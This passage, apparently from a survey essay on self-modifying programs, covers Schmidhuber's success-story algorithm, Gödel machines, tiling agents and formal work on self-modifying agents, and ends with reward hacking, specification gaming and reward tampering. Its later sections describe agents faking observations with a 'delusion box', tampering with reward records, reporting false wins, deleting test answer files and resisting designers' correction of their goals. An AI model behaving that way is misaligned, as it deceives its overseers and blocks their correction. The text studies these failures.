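The reward rate since the later change, 0.110 per step, is lower than the 0.117 since the earlier one, so the program undoes the later change. It then compares 0.117 with the lifetime average of 0.100 and keeps the earlier change. The program undoes the later change even though reward since then has been above the lifetime average, because it received more between the two changes, 48 units in 400 steps, or 0.120 per step.

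The program needs to test only the change at the top of the stack. The older changes already met the criterion at an earlier checkpoint, and if reward has sped up again since the latest change, they must still meet it. The program therefore tests an older change again only after undoing every later one.

Schmidhuber also counted the time spent on the test itself. Restoring an old version takes a few steps, during which the program earns no reward, so undoing one change could lower the reward rate enough to make the next change fail the test.

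### Credit for what a change makes possible

Whether a change survives is based on the average reward per step after it, including the effects of later changes. Suppose a program earns 0.1 units of reward per step. At time 1,000 it makes change A, which affects only how it searches for further changes. At time 1,500 the new search method leads to change B, and reward doubles to 0.2 per step. By time 2,500 the program has earned 350 units. Its average reward per step is 0.14 over its whole life, 0.167 since A and 0.2 since B. Because each average is higher than the one before, both changes survive, although A never improved performance directly.

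Unlike Holland's bucket brigade, the success-story algorithm doesn't divide credit between changes. The 200 units earned since B count in favor of both A and B. The calculation also can't show that A led to B, because the numbers would be the same if the program would have found B without A.

The timing of the checkpoints also matters. If the program had tested A at time 1,400, before finding B, reward would have been arriving no faster than before A, and the program would have undone A. Schmidhuber therefore let the program influence when the tests took place. In his 1995 version, an instruction marked the end of a series of changes, and no test took place until the program ran that instruction.

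Schmidhuber gave two reasons for this. Rewards may come long after the actions that earned them, and two changes may help together even though each is harmful alone. If the program tested each change immediately, it would never keep such a pair. A program could use the same instruction to put off an unfavorable test, but not indefinitely. The waiting time counted in the reward rate, and every instruction kept a small minimum probability, so the program would eventually end the series.

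### Luck, changing tasks and passengers

The success-story criterion compares reward before and after a change, but it doesn't establish whether the change caused any difference. Suppose rewards come at random and the periods before and after a change are equally long. Even if the change has no effect, it will pass its first test about half the time, because reward is as likely to be higher in the later period as in the earlier one. Unlike COMPOSER's test, the criterion doesn't require more evidence when results vary widely.

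Schmidhuber accepted this, writing that the program would never have proof that a change had caused a higher reward. The program runs only once, so it has only one record of what followed each change, and the method assumes that whatever has seemed useful so far will stay useful until there is evidence against it. A longer wait before the test reduces the effect of luck but also leaves a bad change in place for longer.

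Changes in the world cause a different error. A useless change survives if the task becomes easier just after it, because reward then comes faster. If the task becomes harder, reward slows down and the program may undo changes that were helping. Schmidhuber thought it misleading to ask what happens when "the task changes", because the program has only one task, to collect reward. When reward falls, the program can't determine whether the world has changed or one of its earlier actions has had a delayed effect. He expected it to keep undoing changes until the remaining policy suited both the old conditions and the new ones.

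This is a reasonable way to pursue reward without further information. But which changes survive depends on the order in which events happened, so the surviving changes may not be the ones that helped.

A harmless or harmful change can also survive because of a good one made later. Suppose a program earns 0.10 per step and makes a change that lowers its true rate to 0.09. By luck it earns 0.11 until the next checkpoint, so the change passes. A second change then raises the rate to 0.20. As long as the second change keeps passing, the program never retests the first, although it would earn more without it.

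Schmidhuber recognized this possibility too. He wrote that when a harmful change looks useful, it is typically because later, truly useful changes have more than made up for it, and he did not think this a catastrophe. The program could still reverse the old change with a new one, but it would have to come across that reversal while searching, because it can't remove an entry from the middle of the stack.

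In Schmidhuber's experiments, the program hardly ever undid changes made before its ten most recent successful series, and he described the oldest entries as extremely safe. These may have been good changes, but one would also expect old entries to survive in a stack, where each new success protects everything beneath it.

Undoing a change doesn't undo its effects on the world. If a new policy leads a robot into a pit, the robot is still in the pit after the old policy is restored, and it has to earn reward from there.

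### The first experiments

Schmidhuber tested the method on two small tasks. In one, the program had to write the numbers 0 to 29 into 30 matching locations. Every 1,000 steps, it received a reward equal to the number of correct locations, and all 30 were reset to zero. Because one location was supposed to hold zero, the program received a reward of 1 even if it did nothing.

He ran the program for a billion steps with its self-modifying instructions switched off and again with them on. The average reward was 1.4 out of 30 without self-modification, but with it the average had reached 23.7 by the end and was still rising. The program made 36,729 changes to its probabilities in the first million steps alone, but only 185 were on the stack at the end.

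The other task was to find a goal in a maze of 54 squares. At the end of the run with self-modification, the program needed about 80 steps per trip on average, and its shortest trip had taken 22. For the run without self-modification, Schmidhuber reported an average of 12,637 steps. The total reward he reported for that run implies an average of about 1,270, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint, but the improvement is large either way.

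In the maze run, the record for the shortest trip stayed at 83 steps for more than 5 million steps, then fell six times within about 2.4 million. Schmidhuber thought the program had made a "revolutionary" change that opened the way to smaller ones. The criterion should credit early changes like this, but he didn't rerun the program without it to see whether the later improvements depended on it.

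These experiments show that the program learned, but not how much the success-story criterion contributed, because they compared it with a program that couldn't change itself. A better comparison would have been a program that made the same sorts of changes but never undid them.

### Adaptive Levin search

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, made that comparison, using a different source of changes. *Levin search*, named after the mathematician Leonid Levin, looks for a program that solves a problem by trying many programs and giving more running time to the more probable ones. It works in phases. In a phase with budget *B*, it runs each program whose probability *p* is at least 1/*B* for up to

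p × B / c steps

where *c* is a constant. If no program solves the problem, it doubles *B* and continues. With *c* at 0.005, as in these experiments, a program with a probability of 1/9 gets about 356 steps when *B* is 16. Programs that never stop do little harm because each one has a time limit.

Levin search alone solved a maze with 952 free squares. The simulated agent could detect only whether the way was open in front or to either side, so many places looked the same to it. After about 97 million steps, the search found a program of four instructions that produced a shortest path of 127 steps. Two versions of Q-learning with similarly limited information had not solved the maze after a billion steps. A third version, which knew its exact position, took only about 695,000 steps, so the maze was hard mostly because the other learners lacked that information.

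Ordinary Levin search starts afresh on every problem. *Adaptive Levin search* raises the probability of the instructions in each successful program. If an instruction has probability *P* and the learning rate is γ, its new probability is

P + γ × (1 − P)

and the alternatives at the same place in the program become less likely. With nine equally likely instructions and γ at 0.2, the probability of a successful instruction rises from 0.11 to 0.29. A program of four such instructions becomes about 46 times as likely. A program with a different instruction in all four places becomes less than half as likely as before, which is a problem if the next task requires it.

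The success-story algorithm can undo a program's changes to itself when they seem to slow the program down. *Solving POMDPs with Levin Search and EIRA* (Wiering and Schmidhuber, 1996) combined the algorithm, then called EIRA, with Levin search.

In the 1997 experiment, an agent looked for goals in a 23-by-23-square maze. It began with four goals, and the researchers added a more distant one after every ten rounds until there were seven. Shorter paths earned more reward. Whenever the set of goals changed, the researchers either reset the probabilities or let the agent carry them over. The table gives the number of steps in thousands.

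| Method | Whole experiment | First rounds with each set of goals | Last rounds with each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin search, no learning | – | 39,385 | – |
| Adaptive, reset | 1,670 | 1,600 | 6.9 |
| Adaptive, carried over | 1,820 | 980 | 29.7 |
| Adaptive with success-story algorithm, reset | 1,050 | 984 | 6.2 |
| Adaptive with success-story algorithm, carried over | 873 | 671 | 9.9 |

Most of the improvement over plain Levin search came from adapting the probabilities, not from undoing the adjustments. Carrying over earlier learning hurt when adjustments were never undone, raising the total from 1,670 to 1,820, but helped when the success-story algorithm could undo them, lowering the total from 1,050 to 873. In that last run, only 63 adjustments remained at the end, compared with 996 when nothing was undone.

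Schmidhuber and colleagues described a case in which the agent, after finding the fifth goal, strongly favored the simplest program that reached it. This preference was a poor starting point for finding the sixth. When the search continued without enough new reward, the algorithm undid some recent adjustments. This made the jump instruction, which the solution for the sixth goal needed, more likely again.

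Reward had slowed partly because the sixth goal was harder to reach, so the slowdown did not reliably measure how bad the adjustments were. Undoing them helped because they were too specialized, but a harder task would have counted against good adjustments too.

The comparison used the best of 95 learning rates for each method. The success-story algorithm also made the choice of learning rate less critical. With it, the agent found all the goals within 100 million steps at every rate, while without it, many of the higher rates failed when the agent carried its knowledge over. This is the best evidence in these papers that the algorithm itself helped, though it comes from one maze and one order of tasks.

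### Incremental self-improvement

In the other half of the 1997 paper, Schmidhuber and colleagues returned to programs that change themselves, a method they called *incremental self-improvement*. The researchers had fixed the formula for adjusting probabilities in adaptive Levin search. In incremental self-improvement, the program had one instruction that raised a chosen probability by 15% and another that ended a series of changes, and it had to learn when and where to use them.

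The task was to compute five functions of increasing difficulty, from x + y to (x + y − z)⁸. The program received a reward of 1 for an answer within 0.0001 of the correct one and nothing otherwise. Harder functions gradually replaced easier ones as its rewards sped up. After about 100 million trials it computed the last function almost perfectly, and its most probable instructions were these:

1. Subtract y from z.
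2. Subtract the result from x, which gives x + y − z.
3. Multiply the result by itself.
4. Multiply the new result by itself.
5. Multiply that result by itself, then return to the start.

The researchers estimated that random search for the last function would take about 10¹⁷ trials, a billion times as many as the program needed. But the program, unlike random search, could learn from the easier functions first. It could reuse its solution for (x + y − z)⁴ and add one multiplication, so the gradual sequence probably accounts for much of the difference. The researchers did not test the same sequence without the success-story algorithm.

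About 200 of roughly 500,000 changes survived. The program used the probability-raising instruction much more often early in its life and much less near the end. Schmidhuber and colleagues interpreted this as the program learning when self-modification was useful, but they said the graph gave only a vague idea of what was going on.

They also described experiments in which several programs learned at once. In one, two agents had to cooperate in a space of 600 by 500 pixels. The first had to find a key and open a door for the second, which then had to find another key and open the way to the goal. The agent that reached the goal received a reward of 5 and the other received 3, with no reward for the steps in between. Over 130,000 trials, the average trial length fell by a factor of 60 (mean of four runs). Several versions of Q-learning could not solve the task.

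In another experiment, each of three agents chased one of the others, earning 1 for a catch and losing 1 for being caught. Each agent's task became harder as the others improved, but the agents still accumulated surviving changes because they lost reward more and more slowly. The criterion requires only that the rate of reward improve, so it can work even when total reward is negative. But no change can pass if reward gets steadily worse whatever the program does, which the researchers listed as a limitation.

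### Why the reward must be real

The success-story algorithm needs a reward from outside, which it takes as given and uses to decide which changes to keep. In all these experiments, the researchers based the reward on something they could check, such as whether an agent had reached a goal or a number was correct.

In 1995 Schmidhuber listed Lenat's Eurisko among earlier systems that were quite limited, lacked a convincing way to assign credit across the whole program, or both. The 1997 paper added that Lenat's approach needed occasional human help to define which concepts were interesting. Both criticisms are fair, but Schmidhuber's programs had an outside reward, which AM lacked.

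Replacing the reward with an internal rating would defeat the purpose of the test. Suppose Eurisko had used the success-story criterion with increases in Worth as the reward. As a bookkeeping error gave H59 false credit, reward would have accumulated faster, so the criterion would have favored keeping H59.

Eurisko's fleet battles are a fairer comparison because they provided an outside result. Without relying on Lenat's regular reviews, a success-story test might have removed heuristics that were followed by worse fleets. But it would still have credited H59 if H59 had appeared just before the fleets improved for other reasons.

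The program must also be unable to change the test. Schmidhuber called his version an "unmodifiable top-level credit assignment strategy". The program's instructions could write to its working memory and change its probabilities, but could not rewrite the test or the record of reward. Eurisko's protected layer served a similar purpose, but Schmidhuber's also compared the program's changes with results from outside.

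### Later tests and uses

Schmidhuber's group continued to use the method for a few years. *Solving a complex prisoner's dilemma with self-modifying policies* (Zhao and Schmidhuber, 1998) applied it to a game in which each player is tempted to betray the other. But the method did not become widely known. In *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (2011), Schmidhuber described it as "waiting to be re-discovered" and claimed that a program using it learns to extend its tests until its reward statistics are reliable. The 1997 function experiment can't support that claim, because the researchers fixed the tests to occur after every fifth reward.

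*Learning to learn with active adaptive perception*, a 2019 preprint from the University of Southampton, rebuilt the version Schmidhuber (1999) published in *A General Method for Incremental Self-Improvement and Multi-agent Learning in Unrestricted Environments*. The experiments used ten easy and ten difficult mazes, with lifetimes of up to 80 million steps. Unlike Schmidhuber's version, the rebuilt one did not count computation as time, so the reward rate no longer reflected all the time spent learning.

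In the difficult mazes, the basic self-modifying program learned little more than a preference for one direction. A modern neural network with memory took nearly optimal routes in four of the ten mazes but often got stuck in the rest. A combined system, in which the self-modifying policy decided when to use the network, did about as well in those four mazes and rarely got stuck in the others. All the self-modifying programs used the success-story algorithm, so the results don't show what it contributed.

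A small, informal reimplementation, cybertronai's *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*, tested this directly by training an agent to reach each corner of a 5-by-5 maze in turn. The table shows how often the agent reached the current corner near the end of training on that corner, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Corner 1 | Corner 2 | Corner 3 | Corner 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the success-story algorithm | 100% | 100% | 43% | 90% | 83% |
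| Without it | 100% | 65% | 50% | 63% | 70% |
| Fresh start for each corner | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The algorithm helped with two of the corners and did slightly worse on the third. Starting afresh worked best for every corner because each was easy to learn alone, so there was little to gain from keeping earlier knowledge.

This version also shows that the criterion can fail when the task changes. Whenever the goal moved, reward fell, and the first tests on the new task set off what cybertronai called a "stack-clearing avalanche". Waiting at least 200 steps before testing any change fixed this. The experiment used a much smaller maze than the original and produced its changes with a standard learning rule, so it is a test of the general idea, not a replication of the 1997 results.

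Later methods from Schmidhuber's circle pursued the same goal in different ways. *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022) describes *fitness monotonic execution*, which lets neural networks modify themselves and gives more running time to the versions that perform better. This method compares several stored versions with each other, whereas the success-story algorithm compares one program with its own past performance. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of programs that improve themselves, still cites the success-story papers.

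Schmidhuber came to prefer methods with stronger guarantees. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, from 2002, he described earlier attempts to adapt Levin search to a series of tasks as heuristic, suboptimal and prone to overfitting. His *Goedel Machines*, which describes a design for a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile, notes that the success-story algorithm measures the usefulness of changes by experience and doesn't necessarily favor those that are provably optimal.

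## Which goals should judge a change to the goals: formal work since 2003

The success-story algorithm tests a change only after the program has made it, so a bad change can do harm before the test removes it. The program Schmidhuber proposed in *Gödel Machines* (2003) can rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the rewrite will bring more expected reward than continuing with the present code. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who studied formulas that refer to themselves.

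A program that can rewrite every part of itself can also rewrite its goals. It then needs a rule for whether to judge the change by the old goals or the new ones.

### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. One deals with the outside world and can use any ordinary learning method. The other, the *proof searcher*, looks for useful rewrites. The machine's aim is to maximize its *utility*, which is typically the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life:

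u = expected value of r(now) + r(next step) + … + r(last step)

The searcher's proofs start from axioms, statements that the machine takes as given. Schmidhuber lists six groups.

| Axioms | What they describe |
|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the machine's memory |
| Reward | Which inputs count as reward, and what actions and computation cost |
| Environment | What the designers assume about how the world responds |
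| Uncertainty | Probability theory, arithmetic and the handling of symbols |
| Initial state | The machine's starting contents, including its own code |
| Utility | The overall goal |

To find proofs, the searcher uses a form of Levin search to try out short programs that write them. These programs can add only three kinds of line to a proof: an axiom, a valid inference from earlier lines, or an observed fact about the machine's memory. They also propose rewrites. The search succeeds when a proof ends in a *target theorem*:

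u(switch to the rewrite at time t) > u(keep running the present code at time t)

The time *t* is slightly in the future because checking the proof and switching take time. If *t* has not yet passed, the machine runs the rewrite, which may also replace the proof searcher.

If the machine keeps its present code, it continues to search for something better. Suppose its expected future reward is 100 if it never changes, and it finds a rewrite that would raise this to 110 but end all further searching. If the present searcher would soon find a rewrite worth 120, and the search would reduce the reward by 5, keeping the present code is worth 115. The machine then can't prove the target theorem for the first rewrite, provided its axioms are true. Schmidhuber calls any change that passes this test globally optimal, but it is optimal only compared with what the current searcher could find later.

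Like the success-story algorithm, the comparison also credits a change for later changes it makes possible, but without waiting for them. A benchmark score can miss this kind of value. Wang, Piękos and colleagues report in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* a mismatch between the scores of recent self-modifying coding agents and their potential for further self-improvement.

But the same comparison makes proofs harder to find, because the machine has to prove that waiting would not be better. Schmidhuber pointed out that the machine need not calculate either utility exactly. If a rewrite makes part of the searcher twice as fast and takes almost no time to install, the machine may be able to prove that switching is better without knowing how much reward it will earn.

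### Useful changes without proofs

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some useful rewrites may therefore have no proof, and others may have proofs that the machine can't find in its lifetime, so it has to ignore both kinds.

A proof can also mislead if an axiom is false. Suppose a robot's battery life is ten hours according to the axioms but really six. The machine might prove that it should no longer recharge after five hours of use, and the robot would then run out of power.

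The history of self-modifying programs suggests that a test can give good reason to keep a change that nobody can prove useful. Samuel could not prove that his changes to the checkers program were improvements, and COMPOSER kept rules based on measured running times. These cases count against Schmidhuber's argument that if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, "humans cannot do much either". *Gödel Machines* is also purely theoretical. Schmidhuber left open which general theorems a practical machine should start with to avoid proving everything from scratch.

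Several later systems are named after the Gödel machine but do not require a proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark results instead, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) require statistical evidence for each change and limit the total risk of error across all changes, as PALO did. They describe this guarantee as weaker than a proof, and their experiments used numerical and synthetic problems. A total risk of 10%, for example, might allow 5% for the first change, 2.5% for the second, and so on.

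Such tests can fail if the program also changes whatever evaluates it. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) notes that the data and the evaluator may come from the same policy that the agent is updating. Its system leaves the underlying model unchanged and lets the agent modify only a small add-on and the surrounding software. Each modification must pass a statistical test, and each test uses part of a fixed allowance for error.

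### A proof depends on the goal it starts from

A proof can replace a trial by establishing in advance what the trial would have measured, but it still depends on the utility function, which is one of its axioms. Even a Gödel machine could have proved a rule like H59 useful if its goal had been the total Worth of its heuristics.

Schmidhuber considered whether the machine might install a "bogus" utility function that assigned enormous rewards. He answered that it could not, because it would first have to prove that the rewrite was useful according to its present utility function. The machine could still adopt a new goal that passed this test, such as a simpler one that leads to the same actions with less computation.

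*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which relates a newer design to the Gödel machine, is stricter. The axioms and utility function come from outside the program, which can read but not change them.

### Trusting a successor

A machine that rewrites its proof searcher also has to trust proofs that the new searcher has not yet found. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose a program acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and must decide whether to hand over to a faster program that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system. It can't check the successor's actions individually because it can't predict them, so it needs to prove the general principle that whatever the system proves safe is safe. But by Martin Löb's theorem, a system that can prove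 "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X. A system that could prove this principle for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The program could still trust a successor with a weaker proof system, but each generation would then be able to prove less than the last.

Researchers have proposed several ways around this. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) constructs an unusual formal system in which each program can approve the next, but describes a solution in a standard system as unlikely. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the rules for knowledge and belief so that Löb's argument no longer works. *Working through a small tiling result* suggests proving that the successor will have a safety proof for whatever it does, rather than proving directly that its actions are safe,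 but calls this approach brittle. Critics have replied that people routinely prove facts about programs without running into the problem. Another option is to keep the top-level test fixed, as in Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, but then the program can never improve it.

### The delusion box

Even a program that always judges changes by its original goals may satisfy those goals in an unintended way, because its utility often depends on what it observes. Ring and Orseau examined this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), using four idealized agents with unlimited computing power and an imaginary device called the *delusion box*. The box sits between the world and the agent's sensors, and the agent can program it to replace any observation with another.

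| What the agent seeks | What it does with the box |
|---|---|
| Reward | Sets the reward signal to its maximum |
| A goal defined by its observations | Produces the observations that satisfy the goal |
| Correct predictions of its observations | Produces a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge of its environment | Avoids using it consistently |

The reward seeker doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and average *r* without the box, it will start using the box by the time its estimated probability that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r). If *r* is 0.5, this threshold is about 67%.

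The threshold can be much lower for the goal seeker, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If reaching the goal without the box takes 10 steps and the box can produce the right observations in 3, the threshold is 2^(3−10), or less than 1%.

The knowledge seeker avoids the box because it learns nothing new about the world from faked observations. That makes it a good explorer but doesn't help a designer who wants an agent to do some other job. Ring and Orseau presented their results as arguments, not as fully rigorous theorems.

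They noted that a Gödel machine would not prevent an agent from using the box. For instance, one of Schmidhuber's example axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular bits of memory, which only outside inputs can change, both equal 1. If the machine can program a box to send those inputs, it may be able to prove that doing so maximizes its utility, without any change to its utility function. Researchers now call this *reward tampering*, which means raising the score by altering the process that computes or records it.

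In a second version of the model, the environment could also read and rewrite the agent's code. An agent that can give itself the maximum reward could then lose it only if something changed its code and stopped it from using the box. Ring and Orseau argued that in a simplified case, this agent's best behavior is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive.

Bill Hibbard proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent should calculate utility from its model of the world instead of directly from its observations. An agent that knew it had programmed a delusion box to fake its observations would then understand that they did not show real success. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this depends on an accurate model, but argues that a bad model would cause simpler and more serious failures anyway, such as mistaking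 a pistol for a hair dryer.

### Three ways to judge a change of goals

Hibbard also showed that an agent would not change its utility function if it modified itself only when the change was strictly better by its present goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) extended this result and compared this way of judging a change with two others. In its model, one part of each action affects the world and the other chooses the agent's goals or policy for the next step. The agent values its future by adding up the utility *u* of each outcome, discounted by a factor γ per step, as in FERMAT's objective. The paper's three agents, one for each way of judging a change, differ in which goals *u* represents and in whether they foresee how a change will affect their later actions.

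- The *hedonistic* agent judges each future outcome by the goals it will have at that time.
- The *ignorant* agent judges by its present goals and assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever change it makes.
- The *realistic* agent also judges by its present goals, but foresees how the change will affect its actions.

Suppose an agent can either do work worth 10 by its current goals or change its goals so that every outcome is worth 1,000. After the change it has no reason to work, so assume it does nothing, which is worth 0 by its original goals.

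| Agent | Value of keeping its goals | Value of changing them | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 1,000 | Change |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Either |
| Realistic | 10 | 0 | Keep |

Everitt and colleagues limit each outcome's utility to between 0 and 1, so in their model these values would be 0.01 and 1 instead of 10 and 1,000. Dividing every value by 1,000 doesn't change the choices.

The hedonistic agent compares values measured on two different scales, like the game player whose score rose because it changed how draws count. Everitt and colleagues proved that it is always optimal for such an agent to adopt goals that give every outcome the highest possible value.

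The ignorant agent uses the right scale but makes a false prediction. It expects to keep working after the change, so it values both choices at 10 and may make the change by accident. Under the theorem for this agent, a self-modification never affects the value the agent expects, so it has no reason to avoid a harmful one.

The realistic agent sees that the change would stop it from doing the honest work. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by its original goals. Hibbard's result had left open what happens when changing and not changing seem equally good. The new theorem shows that the agent can then choose either without doing worse.

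They illustrated this with a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it enter a command that sets its utility to 1 forever. A hedonistic program would use the command, but a realistic one would not, because it would predict that it would then stop trying to win. But the theorem does not rule out the realistic program altering the chess software to report wins that never happened. Its goals would stay the same but its inputs would be false, as with the delusion box.

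Judging by present goals can also preserve a mistake. Suppose the designers realize they gave the agent the wrong goals and want to install new ones. The new goals would lead it to do different work, worth only 2 by its present goals. The realistic agent expects 10 from carrying on, so it resists the correction. Everitt and colleagues listed this as a remaining problem. They also warned that if an agent's utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want, a realistic agent will have an incentive to stop the learning. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, because exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

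### The assumptions behind the theorem

The realistic agent's guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The agent must choose perfectly and know what each self-modification will do to it, and its utility function must express what people want. In the model, the agent can make any change at any time, and neither its utility nor its beliefs about the world depend directly on the changes.

The first assumption is a particular problem for a theory of self-improvement, because an agent with an optimal policy can't choose better actions by changing itself, though it might make the same decisions faster. Samuel's program, Eurisko and PRODIGY changed themselves because they were far from optimal. The theorem shows that perfect agents can avoid damaging themselves, but not how an imperfect agent can recognize an improvement.

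Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied what happens when the agent makes small mistakes. They first considered an agent whose choices are worth at most ε less than the best possible ones. They proved that its expected loss of future value at step *t* can be as large as about

ε / γ^(t−1)

up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ), which is everything the agent could gain.

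The reason is that the agent gives later outcomes less weight. With γ at 0.9, a loss of 1 at step 45 counts as only about 0.01 at step 1. An agent that allows itself an error of 0.01 may therefore accept a self-modification that will cost it that much later. If ε is 0.01, the limit on the loss grows as follows:

| Step | Largest possible loss, approximately |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
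| 67 | 10, the maximum |

None of this is a serious loss by the discounted standard the agent starts with. It matters if the designers care as much about later steps as early ones and introduced the discount only to make planning easier. A smaller γ allows faster deterioration.

Tětek and colleagues found that other kinds of error don't grow in this way. Suppose an agent chooses perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. With γ at 0.9, its loss is at most 0.2, however many chances it has to modify itself. If instead its beliefs about the next observation are wrong by up to 0.01 in probability, the limit is about 1.65. Such an agent doesn't make changes that look harmful by its slightly inaccurate standards, so the original error doesn't build up.

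These are worst cases, not predictions of what a typical agent would do. In the model, the agent also has unlimited power to change itself, and no person can correct it. Even so, the results undermine the idea that a nearly perfect agent must be nearly as safe as a perfect one.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* builds on a 2025 theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, under which an agent with consistent probabilities and unlimited logical ability never strictly prefers to modify itself. The theorem requires the agent to know exactly what its future self will choose, and the paper relaxes this requirement. If the agent's knowledge is off by an amount worth 0.05, for example, it may see an advantage of up to 0.05 in modifying itself. For this apparent advantage to disappear, the error would have to shrink toward zero as the agent learned, which the result doesn't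 guarantee.

This limit applies to the advantage an agent sees in one decision, whereas Tětek and colleagues measured damage that can appear many steps later, so the two results don't conflict. Neither shows whether a modified program will still learn well from new data. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) identifies this question as missing from the earlier theories.

Abram Demski, one of the researchers behind the 2025 theorem, has since turned to trust between reasoners with limited abilities. According to his profile at MATS, a research mentoring program, he models human scientific and philosophical progress as one such reasoner and AI progress as another, and asks when one should trust the other.

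## From early failures to the idea of specification gaming

Ring and Orseau's delusion box was a thought experiment, but real programs had also satisfied their stated objectives in ways nobody intended. In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, combined several informal collections of such cases into a public list, which began with 30 examples. A later copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has two entries for Eurisko but no separate entries for AM, Samuel's checkers program or Holland's classifier systems.

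### Goodhart's law and its variants

Economists already called the general problem Goodhart's law. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The usual short version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four ways this can happen:

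- *Regressional*: the measure contains error, so choosing whatever scores highest partly selects for lucky errors.
- *Extremal*: the measure tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. When Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed in 1994, some grew very tall and moved fast by falling over.
- *Causal*: the measure and the goal usually go together, but changing the measure directly does not change the goal. One hobbyist trained a robot vacuum cleaner to go fast without hitting its bumpers, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back.
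- *Adversarial*: someone with different goals exploits the measure, as when a student copies another's homework to get a good grade.

To illustrate the regressional variant, suppose a change's score is its true value plus an independent error, and that the true value and the error are normally distributed with the same variance. A change that scores 10 points above average then has an expected true value only 5 points above average. If the error has three times the variance of the true value, the figure falls to 2.5. This happens even if nothing in the program exploits the score.

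### Reward hacking, specification gaming and reward tampering

AI researchers took up the problem under other names. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) included "reward hacking" among five practical problems. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a reward for seeing no mess might switch off its vision. The paper listed Goodhart's law among the causes. Another was that a physical computer has to calculate the reward, so an agent that acts on the world may be able to interfere with the calculation.

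*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who breed programs and simulated creatures by mutation and selection. A post about the collection, *The many ways AIs behave badly*, mentions solving a proxy instead of the real problem, cheating on tests and exploiting bugs. Krakovna's list drew on this collection and several others, including one by Catherine Olsson, a researcher at Google. Olsson told *Wired* that the algorithms of the time did what people told them to do, even when people had meant something else (Simonite, 2018).

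In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behavior that satisfies "the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The older term, "reward hacking", also remains in use. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* explains specification gaming to policymakers, while Hasegawa-Johnson's *Reward Hacking* teaches the older term to computer science students.

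*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes flaws in an objective from tampering with the process that applies it. An agent can tamper with the reward function itself or with the information the function receives.

Two entries on Krakovna's list show the difference between a flawed objective and tampering. Both involve GenProg, which repairs software by evolutionary search. In one case, the objective was flawed because the test checked only whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In the other, the test compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. GenProg's solution tampered with this information by deleting the file, and it output nothing.

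### How Eurisko got onto the list

The first Eurisko entry describes a "game-playing agent" that "accrues points" by falsely naming itself as the author of valuable items. It cites Johnson's 1984 article and credits Olsson and Stuart Armstrong with finding the example. Armstrong's earlier list, *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, repeats Johnson's account almost word for word. It also combines two faults that Johnson described one after the other: heuristics that kept triggering themselves in an infinite loop, and the heuristic that took credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

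The story had changed further by the time it appeared on Krakovna's list. H59 was one rule inside Eurisko, and its Worth was not a game score. It probably appeared before Lenat used Eurisko for Traveller. He added heuristics H61, H62 and H63 by hand to manage the simulated battles, and his record for the energy gun dates from June 1981. If he numbered the heuristics in order, H59 came before those three.

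According to the second entry, Eurisko exploited loopholes in Traveller by building a very large number of "stationary and defenseless ships". This matches neither fleet in Lenat's paper, since most of the 1981 ships were heavily armored and most of the 1982 ships were very fast. Eurisko did exploit loopholes, so the error hardly affects the list's main point, but it makes the list a poor source for what the program did.

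Krakovna's later comments suggest that H59 had little influence on her view of tampering. She wrote that there were no real examples yet of an agent gaining control of its reward channel, probably because agents at the time could take too few kinds of action. H59 comes close to being an example, since it could write to the record that determined its own rating.

### Sorting the early cases

The early failures differ in what went wrong.

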